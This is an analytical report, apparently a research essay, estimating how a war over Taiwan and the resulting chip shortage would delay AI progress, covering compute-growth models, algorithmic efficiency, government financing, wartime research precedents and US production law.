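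Deliberate damage could stop production for months or years. Yadav and Reason think Taiwan is unlikely to demolish its factories, because doing so would ruin its economy even if it won the war. They find it more plausible that engineers would spoil the photomasks, the patterned plates that carry a chip's design, or contaminate the mirrors and lasers inside the extreme-ultraviolet machines. TSMC could replace the masks within months if the designs survived, but replacement machines would have to come from ASML. The machines also reportedly have a remote shutdown function, and if it were used, the length of the outage would depend heavily on whether the owner could reverse it.

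Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, has advocated destroying Taiwan's chip factories to keep them from China. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations replies that this would not deter an invasion, because China's claim to the island has little to do with chips. If that is right, a plan to destroy the factories would lengthen the shortage without making war less likely.

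Taiwan's chip engineers could leave the island, but its factories could not be moved. Yadav and Reason consider evacuating a small group with rare skills more practical than moving the whole workforce, and suggest Japan or South Korea as destinations. Taiwan would have to hold out long enough for the engineers to leave, and someone would have to identify the irreplaceable ones in advance. A few thousand experienced engineers could shorten the recovery in Arizona or Japan by years. But if Taiwan survived the war, its own factories would have to restart without them, and some might not want to return.

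## How far AI progress depends on new chips

If an invasion cut the supply of new AI chips by 90%, the delay to AI development would depend on how much AI progress comes from better methods and whether researchers can keep finding better methods without a growing supply of chips. Under plausible assumptions about both, a two-year cut would delay AI development by about 6 to 18 months.

### A model in which progress follows compute

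Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the most explicit argument that compute sets the pace. They had in mind companies that can't keep raising their spending, but their reasoning applies equally to companies that can't get chips. Their model has four quantities:

- Y, the time horizon at a 50% success rate
- C, the compute that goes into training a model
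- E, the compute that goes into experiments
- A, the algorithmic multiplier, which turns training compute into effective compute

The first assumption is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function at this stage. The second assumption concerns how fast methods improve:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. Suppose experimental compute grows steadily. If E^λ rises faster than A^β, methods improve faster and faster until A^β catches up. If it rises more slowly, improvement slows down until the two match. Growth settles where they rise together:

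growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues think this takes only months when compute is growing as fast as it is now.

The rest is bookkeeping. With growth measured in logarithms, the growth of effective compute is the growth of C plus the growth of A. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's compute, both grow at the same rate, g, and

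growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which in this model is possible only if γ stayed constant. The exponential growth rate of the time horizon is then a fixed multiple of that of compute, so if compute's rate halves, the time horizon's does too. An appendix to the paper uses 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ β. With those values, the time horizon doubles about every seven months if compute grows fourfold a year, and about every 14 months if compute grows twofold a year.

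The result depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which treats experiments as the only input to better methods and leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues include staff, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The assumption also excludes a software-only take-off, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without new chips. If experiments are the only limit, a million extra AI researchers would not speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only until such a take-off begins, so it can't be evidence that one won't happen.

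### Testing the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family vary in size but were made with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family come mostly from compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

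A single slope roughly fitted the 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. Correcting for the largest Llama models, which had too little training data for their size, raised the R² to 0.95.

This supports only the first half of the model. Because methods are the same within each family, the test can't show whether a chip shortage would slow improvements in methods by leaving researchers less compute for experiments. The time horizons are also rough, because the researchers inferred many of them from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR, the non-profit that devised the measure, usually does.

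They then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown would delay the date when AI succeeds at half of all month-long tasks from 2029, on the old trend, to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed falls in the slow period. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as the Llama and Qwen results weakly suggest, the delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate rises from two years to seven.

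A war would probably cause shorter delays than these. The slowdown in the forecast is permanent, whereas chip factories would eventually recover from a war and compute could grow quickly again. The model also describes the long run, but during a blockade of a few months, researchers would still be working through ideas from experiments they had already done.

So far, time horizons have grown faster than the old trend of one doubling every seven months. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, at at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR's tasks could measure. The old trend reaches a month, or about 167 working hours, in 2029, which means it would reach 16 hours in 2027, roughly a year after Mythos Preview did.

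That raises doubts about a fixed link between compute and progress, though it doesn't test the slowdown predicted to start in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024, even though growth in chip supply had slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since.

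However, world chip sales are an imperfect guide to how much compute the leading developers had. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has tripled each year and Anthropic's has quadrupled. AI progress may therefore still depend on new chips, but less closely than the model implies.

How much progress remains depends heavily on the success rate required. The online essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the best public models can do tasks of only a bit over an hour at 80% reliability. Reaching tasks that take a month of work would require about seven doublings. If advanced AI has to be reliable, a war could still interrupt a lot of progress.

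### How much comes from better methods

The strongest statement on the other side comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, who writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this figure covers all stages of training. Another user replies that the very largest models may have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" of the models.

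Running at 40% of their top speed, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were designed in 2022, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three months. The leading developers have many times that number of chips. A war in Taiwan therefore couldn't stop them from training models like today's, and it probably couldn't stop them from training models several times larger.

Improving on those models without new chips is harder, because the final training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that the final run uses a tenth of all research compute and experiments use the rest. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

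Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the contribution of better methods. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, then used this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The value of k shows how much the score rises with compute when methods stay the same. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models. Any improvement that compute doesn't explain raises b, which rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

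Their figures imply that the score of the best models, which rose by about 0.55 a year, would have risen by about 0.3 a year if compute had stayed fixed and methods had kept improving at the same rate. Better methods would then account for a little over half of all progress. With other plausible values of k, the fixed-compute gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, and the yearly efficiency gain anywhere from onefold (no gain) to fiftyfold.

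Other estimates differ just as much. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold a year from their own model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author admits that the guess is rough and might change from day to day. Nearly all the estimates show large gains, but all the estimates come from years in which developers were also getting many more chips.

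### Whether better methods needed more chips

Some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about a sixth of the compute for the same result at 10^15 operations, and one twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a 2022 rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of training data. The rule made almost no difference at 10^20 operations but cuts the compute needed for today's largest runs by a factor of ten or more.

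If most gains depend on scale in this way, then much of the progress that researchers attributed to better methods came from scaling up, and it would shrink in a chip shortage. However, the experiments behind the first case were very small, and their main result, a gain of more than 20,000-fold over the older design, relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, 2026) describes a separate experiment, also at small scale, that fits the same pattern. Patel and Han trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains come to 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, far less than the sixfold a year that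 Ho and colleagues found for frontier models. The gap is partly because Patel and Han left out the later stages of training, in which developers teach models to reason.

A developer without new chips could still improve its models through better training data, because people can clean up data and write better exercises on the hardware they have. But developers now get much of their best data from other AI models, which need chips to produce it.

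Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that scaling explains much of the measured progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months earlier. Compute grows little in that time, so most of the gain they record must come from the methods. In his hypothetical example, a new design saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times more efficient at 10^25. In a shortage, a developer already working at the larger size would keep that fourfold gain and could still look for other methods that work at that size, but it would lose the extra benefit of going larger.

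Developers can train models with far less compute when chips are scarce, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on better chips. The methods that helped DeepSeek most were again ones that work best at scale. DeepSeek could also learn from rivals with far more compute, but in a worldwide shortage no developer would be so far ahead.

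No leading developer has yet had to work for two years with a nearly fixed number of chips. The progress that Kaplan describes came while Anthropic's spending on compute grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You's figures.

One way to fill the gap is a formula for how researchers and chips combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

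labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A developer that keeps its researchers but has half the compute it planned works at 0.5^0.45, or 73%, of the planned pace. The exponents are a modelling choice, and researchers might run out of useful work sooner than the formula implies. But the formula seems more realistic than either extreme, because researchers would still find better methods during a shortage, only more slowly.

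### A two-year stoppage in numbers

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts growth in sales of new compute at 2.5-fold a year. When sales grow steadily for long enough, total compute grows at the same rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that total compute did grow 2.6-fold in a year.

Let the stock be 1 when the war starts, and suppose that 90% of planned additions fail to arrive for two years.

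planned stock after two years = 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25

planned additions = 6.25 − 1 = 5.25

additions that arrive = 10% of 5.25 = 0.525

actual stock = 1 + 0.525 ≈ 1.53

Developers end up with about 4.1 times less compute than they had planned. Suppose the old growth then resumes. The delay is the time it takes to grow 4.1-fold, and logarithms turn that ratio into years. If progress follows compute alone:

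delay = ln 4.1 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.41 ÷ 0.92 = 1.54 years, or about 18 months

If algorithmic gains continue at sixfold a year regardless, effective compute normally grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year. The shortfall is still 4.1-fold, but progress covers it sooner:

delay = ln 4.1 ÷ ln 15 = 1.41 ÷ 2.71 = 0.52 years, or about 6 months

The example assumes that no chips wear out, that training and research keep the same share of total compute, and that normal growth returns immediately after the two years. The last assumption is optimistic for an invasion. If 90% of planned additions were missing for four years, the two delays would be about 27 months and nine months.

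The growth rate of the stock hardly affects the delays. Emberson's earlier estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, was 3.3-fold a year, which gives delays of 17 and seven months. The rate of algorithmic progress has a somewhat larger effect. Across Epoch AI's whole range, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, the shorter delay varies between about 10 months and about four.

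Whether the algorithmic gains continue makes the largest difference. The table adds two cases in between, both with the same two-year stoppage.

| What happens to better methods during the stoppage | Delay |
|---|---|
| They keep coming at sixfold a year | 6 months |
| They slow as in Tadepalli's formula, with as many researchers as planned | 11 months |
| They slow as in Whitfill and colleagues' version with growing staff | 15 months |
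| They slow in proportion to compute | 18 months |

In the second case, research slows gradually to a little over half the planned pace by the end of the two years. A reasonable central estimate is that a stoppage like this would delay AI progress by around a year, as long as people still do most of the research.

### Worn-out chips, paying customers and damaged data centres

Some chips fail, and they are hard to replace during a shortage. If a tenth of the stock fails each year, and the replacements are among the planned additions that don't arrive, the stock reaches 1.35 after two years instead of 1.53. This adds about two months to the longer delay and less than one month to the shorter one.

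Customer demand could take more compute from research than chip breakdowns do. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the supply of chips to run them, even in peacetime. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for research and 60 for customers. After the stoppage it has about 153. If customers are using 100 by then, research has 53, about 1.3 times what it started with. If the developer limits customers to 60, research has 93, about 2.3 times what it started with.

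Refusing customers would cost the developer much of the income it needs to pay for research, unless a government made up the difference. Developers could also get more chips by outbidding other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute goes to other companies and uses. If the leading developers doubled their share this way, the 18-month delay would fall to about nine months.

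Countries can also attack data centres, as Iran did to some in the Gulf in March 2026 during its war with the United States and Israel. China would find it much harder to bomb data centres in the United States, where, according to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone. Sabotage or a cyberattack on the power supply would be easier, but a week without power would not destroy a data centre's chips.

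An attack that destroyed a fifth of the existing stock of chips would do more harm during a shortage than at other times. If new chips were arriving normally, developers would be only about two weeks behind schedule two years later, because the new chips would soon outnumber the lost ones. During a stoppage, the attack would add nearly two months to the longer delay caused by the stoppage itself.

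| Case | Research compute after two years (6.25 planned) | Delay if progress follows compute | Delay if sixfold gains continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.53 | 18 months | 6 months |
| A tenth of chips fail each year | 1.35 | 20 months | 7 months |
| An attack destroys a fifth of chips at the start | 1.33 | 20 months | 7 months |
| Customers take most of the new compute | 1.31 | 20 months | 7 months |
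| Customers get no new compute | 2.31 | 13 months | 4 months |

Progress in finding better methods matters more than any of these changes. The decision about customers matters next most, and developers could make it within days.

### Before or after AI does most AI research

If the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a war at the end of 2029 would begin with about six times as much compute in place as one at the end of 2027. Advanced AI would also be closer. Suppose it needed only ten times more effective compute when the stoppage began, and that sixfold algorithmic gains continued. Developers would reach it in about 14 months, compared with 10 without the stoppage, so the delay would be four months instead of six.

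The effect of a chip shortage would depend largely on whether people or AI were doing the research by then. A shortage would not reduce the number of human researchers, but AI researchers run on chips, so it would reduce their number as well as the number of experiments. After the two-year stoppage, a developer would have about 24% of the compute it planned. By Tadepalli's formula, it would work at 53% of the planned pace with all its human researchers, but at only 24% if AI did the research and the number of AI researchers fell in proportion to its chips.

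However, AI researchers could increase their research capacity without new chips by finding ways to run more copies of themselves on the same hardware or to make each copy more capable. Whether this would be enough depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI describes the usual measure of this, a number r such that software becomes 2^r times more efficient each time the total research effort to date doubles.

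A software-only take-off requires r to be above 1, assuming that AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 30% less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 1, the doublings come at a steady rate. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress soon becomes very slow.

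The published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. A writer for Epoch AI thinks some are too low because they assume that software improves threefold a year, when the true rate is probably higher. He also thinks they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which would make them too high. On balance, he considers a take-off less likely than he used to, but he gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which software becomes 100,000 times more efficient in a year. If Davidson is right about how companies measure progress, most of the second objection no longer applies, and a take-off becomes more likely again.

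If r is above 1, an invasion that came after AI had taken over AI research might delay advanced AI by only a few weeks. If r is well below 1, the same invasion could cause a longer delay than it would today, because the chip shortage would limit the AI researchers as well as their experiments.

By late 2026, AI was already speeding up AI research, but how much is disputed. AP (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic also had far more compute for research than a year before. Allowing for that brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. Readers can't closely check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most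 informative.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) gives a more sceptical explanation of Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason, and nobody attributed that to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's speed-up was about the same size and may be the same effect happening later.

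Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in December 2026 that progress could keep accelerating as AI takes on more of the research, even if training runs stay about the same size (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). If so, a war in 2027 would still interrupt a field that relies on both people and growing compute, and a fair guess is that it would delay progress by around a year. A war in 2029 could delay it by anything from a few weeks to well over 18 months.

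## Whether governments would replace lost private investment

The delays estimated so far assume developers can keep paying for their chips. A war over Taiwan could also drive away the investors and lenders who provide much of that money. Governments could replace them, but the extra money would speed up AI only if it bought something developers were short of.

### What a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated in February that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year. The table shows how far each economy's GDP would fall that year.

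| Economy | War | Blockade | Higher tension only |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% | – |
| Japan | 14.7% | – | – |
| South Korea | 23% | – | – |

The 40% for Taiwan is an assumption based on losses in other modern wars. The other figures come from models of lost chips, lost trade and falling markets. In these models, a factory that gets half the chips it needs makes half as many products, because nobody can finish a car or a phone without its chips. In the war scenario, makers of advanced electronics outside China lose 75% of their output, and trade between the United States and China stops.

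The true cost could be lower, because Bloomberg Economics assumes for simplicity that a war or blockade lasts a year, though it thinks a war of a few months is plausible and that a blockade would end much sooner. But the cost could also be higher, because the estimate assumes that neither country attacks the other's homeland and leaves out a Chinese ban on mineral exports. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, world GDP would fall by more than 15%.

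A newer Bloomberg estimate, from June 2026, is slightly lower, with world GDP falling by more than 8% and the European Union losing about $2 trillion in the first year, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026). Leonard (2026), in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*, warns that European governments would have only hours to respond and are not set up to move that fast. Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial American embassy in Taipei, said in September that the cost could exceed that of the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026).

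The estimate is least convincing in its assumption about market panic, which is also the part that matters most for AI. Bloomberg Economics models a panic about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But a war over Taiwan would cut off the main product of the world's most valuable companies, which the invasion of Ukraine did not do. The researchers acknowledge that a crash in AI shares and a slump in investment could make the American loss larger than 6.6%.

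### Shares and debts

AI companies make up roughly 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*. If their shares fell by half and no others moved, the index would fall by about 22%.

A fall in share prices doesn't by itself stop anyone from buying chips. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value during one week of November 2026. Prices partly recovered, and the effect on other markets was small.

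Debt is a more serious weakness. In late 2025, the Bank of England expected technology companies to raise about half of their spending on AI infrastructure from outside sources, mostly by borrowing (*Financial Stability Report*, 2025). The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. Their debts and other commitments, such as leases and guarantees, now exceed $4 trillion. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in a developer that spends the money on that company's chips.

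A chip shortage would affect these borrowers differently. Those with finished data centres full of working chips could charge higher rents, so their lenders would probably get their money back, while those with half-built data centres still waiting for chips would have debts and no income from them. Lenders might not be able to tell which borrowers were safe, and might stop lending to all of them.

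The biggest companies could keep investing for a while without lenders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Because the two amounts are close, these companies could pay for most of their current investment themselves unless a recession also cut their income.

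OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed, because they rent nearly all of their hardware and depend on investors as well as customers. But if one of them went bankrupt, the cloud companies would still own the chips it had rented and could rent them to another developer. The bankruptcy would slow AI development by breaking up a research team, and perhaps by leaving chips idle for months during contract disputes.

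So it matters whether a conflict stops the money, the chips, or both.

| | Investors keep paying | Investors withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips keep arriving** | Public money adds to a boom that is already under way | Public money could replace private money almost directly |
| **Chips stop arriving** | Public money mostly raises prices | Public money keeps existing chips in use |

A quarantine that frightened investors but let cargo planes leave Taiwan would belong in the top right of the table, where government spending would make the most difference. An invasion would probably belong in the bottom right.

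### How much a government would have to spend

Replacing all private investment in AI would cost far more per year than any earlier government research project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that world spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, equivalent to about $122 billion today, and NASA at 0.8%, or $244 billion, at the height of the Apollo programme. A government that replaced all AI investment would therefore spend about eight times as much per year as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, or about four times as much if it replaced only the half that comes from outside finance.

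Keeping the existing chips in use would be much cheaper. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter. Their combined spending is a smaller share of GDP than the Manhattan Project's was at its peak, and customers would still pay for part of it.

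Congress approved much larger sums for Covid within weeks. Borrowing was very cheap then, but the Bank of England reports that government bond yields have risen to near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. It also warns that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to shocks. In a war, AI would compete for money with many other needs, including missiles, ships and help for people who had lost their jobs. A 6.6% fall in US GDP would be a loss of about $2 trillion, or twice the world's yearly investment in AI.

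The collapse of private AI investment could let governments borrow somewhat more cheaply than they otherwise would in a war. The Bank thinks that AI companies borrow so much that they may be pushing up interest rates worldwide.

The US government would probably pay to keep the leading developers running, because this would cost relatively little and the armed forces use their models. The government seems much less likely to replace the whole $1 trillion, especially if there were few chips to spend it on. China's government owns the country's largest banks and could tell them to keep lending to AI companies, although China's economy would have shrunk even more.

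### Money without chips

If nobody can make more chips, extra spending raises their price. If 100,000 chips are for sale and buyers spend $4 billion on them, each chip costs $40,000. If a government gives the buyers another $4 billion to spend, each chip costs $80,000 and the buyers still get 100,000 chips.

Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI, even though supply was still growing quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably responsible for much of the extra demand.

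High prices can still help AI research, because the leading developers can outbid the other companies that use most of the world's AI compute. Meta, for example, used about half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, at least until the middle of that year. If research became valuable enough, Meta might rent those chips to a developer or use them for its own research.

Much of a subsidy for developers would end up with the companies that rent them compute. Epoch AI found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. In a shortage, they could raise prices by roughly the amount of the subsidy. A government that wanted a particular developer to have more chips might find it cheaper to order the owners to supply them.

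### What else the money could buy

Governments could spend some of the money on installing chips that had already left Taiwan. Companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 12 to 16 million were running. The rest were on their way to data centres or waiting to be installed. If the delay between purchase and use is similar when a war begins, working compute would keep growing for three to six months after deliveries stopped. Hiring more electricians and builders could shorten that delay.

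Little of the money would go to power stations. Berg and Ho estimate that a single data centre with the computing power of 27 million H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts by the end of 2027, more than New York City's average demand. New gas power stations on that scale might cost about $8 billion, less than 1% of a year's spending on AI. Extra power would also be of little use once every available chip was running.

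More researchers could make up for missing chips, if developers could find them. In the formula from Tadepalli described earlier, the pace of software progress depends slightly more on labour than on compute, so doubling the number of researchers would more than make up for losing half the planned compute. A developer left with 24% of its planned compute after a two-year stoppage would need about three times as many researchers as planned. Nobody could train that many experienced people in two years, so rival companies would mostly pay more for the same staff. Hiring people to write better training data might be easier, because far more people can do it.

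The most useful long-term purchase would be chip factories and packaging plants outside Taiwan. A government could order them on the first day of a war and promise to buy their output even if peace came early. Companies would then have less reason to hesitate to build them. But a new factory would take years to produce chips, so this spending would shorten a long delay but not prevent it.

### What wartime research sped up in the 1940s

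The United States has mobilised science for a war before. In June 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt approved a one-page proposal for a committee on military research, which a year later became the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), the OSRD gave contracts to universities and companies instead of doing the research itself, and it stayed involved until new devices reached the troops. The original committee signed more than 200 contracts in its first year.

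| Financial year | OSRD budget (dollars of the time) |
|---|---|
| 1940–41 | $6.2 million |
| 1941–42 | $39.6 million |
| 1942–43 | $142.5 million |
| Whole war | More than $536 million |

This effort produced big advances in radar, shells that exploded near their targets, and the mass production of penicillin. The MIT laboratory that led the radar work grew to more than 4,000 people. The agency also ran the early atomic weapons research before the Army took it over in 1943.

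The wartime research budget grew 23-fold in two years, but it started from almost nothing, because the federal government had paid for very little outside research before 1940, apart from agriculture. AI developers already have the world's largest private research budgets and employ most of the people who could put more money to use, so the same growth is impossible. Gross and Sampat warn against applying the wartime model too widely, partly because the US research system is now far more developed.

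Most of the wartime successes also began with known science. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, and wartime research found a way to make it in bulk. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) quotes the chemist James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, who held that research in a crisis must draw on "the basic knowledge at hand". Advanced AI would therefore suit a mobilisation if it needs mainly larger training runs and good engineering, but the 1940s give less reason to expect success if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

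The war effort also displaced other research. Medical researchers moved from peacetime diseases to the army's needs. The government ordered inventors to keep their patent applications secret. At the height of the war, these orders covered more than half of applications in the most sensitive fields, and 90% in some. Companies without government contracts moved to other subjects, and inventors found it harder to build on each other's work. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) treats such disruption as one of four trade-offs in crisis research. The others are who sets priorities, how widely to spread the money and who owns the patents.

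Secrecy would help AI developers inside a government project, who could share everything with each other, but it would hurt everyone outside, including university researchers and smaller companies whose published methods the leading developers use.

*The Economics of War*, a theoretical paper, puts the benefit and the cost of military spending into one equation. In *The Economics of War* (2026), productivity depends on m, the share of the economy that goes to the military:

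A(m) = A₀ × (1 + φm − χm²)

Here A₀ is productivity without military spending, φ measures how much military research helps, and χ measures the harm from secrecy and from moving scientists out of other work. Productivity is highest when m = φ ÷ 2χ. With invented values of 2 for φ and 10 for χ, productivity peaks when military spending is 10% of the economy, and is then 10% higher than with no military spending. When spending reaches 20%, the gain disappears, and above that productivity is lower than with no military spending. The equation assumes this rise and fall, so it can't show where the turning point lies in practice, but it explains why evidence from moderate military spending might mislead about a full mobilisation.

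### Whether money could buy the scarce input

The Manhattan Project was short of enriched uranium and plutonium, which no country had made in useful amounts. Money solved this shortage because American companies could build the plants themselves. Workers began building the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, in October 1943 and had it running by September 1944. When copper was scarce, the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets. Its priority rating also put its orders ahead of other buyers' orders.

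America's loss of rubber imports in the Second World War is a closer match to the loss of Taiwan's chips. In early 1942 Japan conquered the countries in South-East Asia that supplied about 90% of America's natural rubber. The United States had about a million tons in stock and used about 600,000 tons a year. The government paid for around 50 plants to make synthetic rubber and its ingredients, and rival companies agreed to share their patents and recipes. By 1945 the country was making more than 700,000 tons a year.

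Synthetic rubber is the best historical reason to think a country can replace a vital import within about three years. A chip shortage would be easier to manage in one respect, because using a chip doesn't use it up. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and the country produced the oil and alcohol it required. A new chip factory needs machines that only ASML can supply, and thousands of people with skills that take years to learn.

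Ukraine's drone industry shows how quickly production can grow when the parts are available to buy. The country made hardly any drones before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had ordered 1.5 million drones that year and could make four million a year. Small companies bought motors, cameras and batteries, many of them from China, and changed their designs within weeks of getting feedback from soldiers.

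Ukraine's weapons production was often limited mainly by money. Its arms makers could produce more than the government could afford, so Denmark and other allies began to pay them directly, which increased production. An AI developer in a war over Taiwan would have the opposite problem, with plenty of money but too few chips to buy.

It is harder to say what other work drone production displaced. Ukraine's exports of computing services fell from more than $7 billion in 2022 to about $6.5 billion in 2024. Some engineers moved into weapons work, but conscription, power cuts and nervous foreign customers also contributed to the decline.

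### Powers to direct chips and companies

Since a government might get more from orders than from subsidies, the law matters as well as the budget. The main American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Berg and Ho report the government used more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. Under this law, the government can:

- make suppliers fill defence orders before others, as with the DX rating described earlier;
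- allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, which could plausibly include time on a cloud company's chips;
- lend money to factories and promise to buy what they make;
- let competitors plan production together with some protection from antitrust law.

A few companies own most AI chips, so US officials would have only those few to deal with. Under the Defense Production Act, officials could order Amazon or Microsoft to serve one developer first, without owning any data centres. Congress has to renew most of the act from time to time, and companies could challenge unusual uses of it in court.

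Taking over a company would be harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A 1948 law does let a president take possession of a plant that refuses a military order, but Congress wrote it with factories in mind. A court would have to decide whether it covered a company that trains AI models. Congress could settle the question with a new law, which it might pass quickly in a war.

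None of these laws could make TSMC's factories in Taiwan work, and they could not easily force a researcher to stay in a job. If many of a company's best people objected to a military project and left, the government would control the chips but lose much of the knowledge it wanted.

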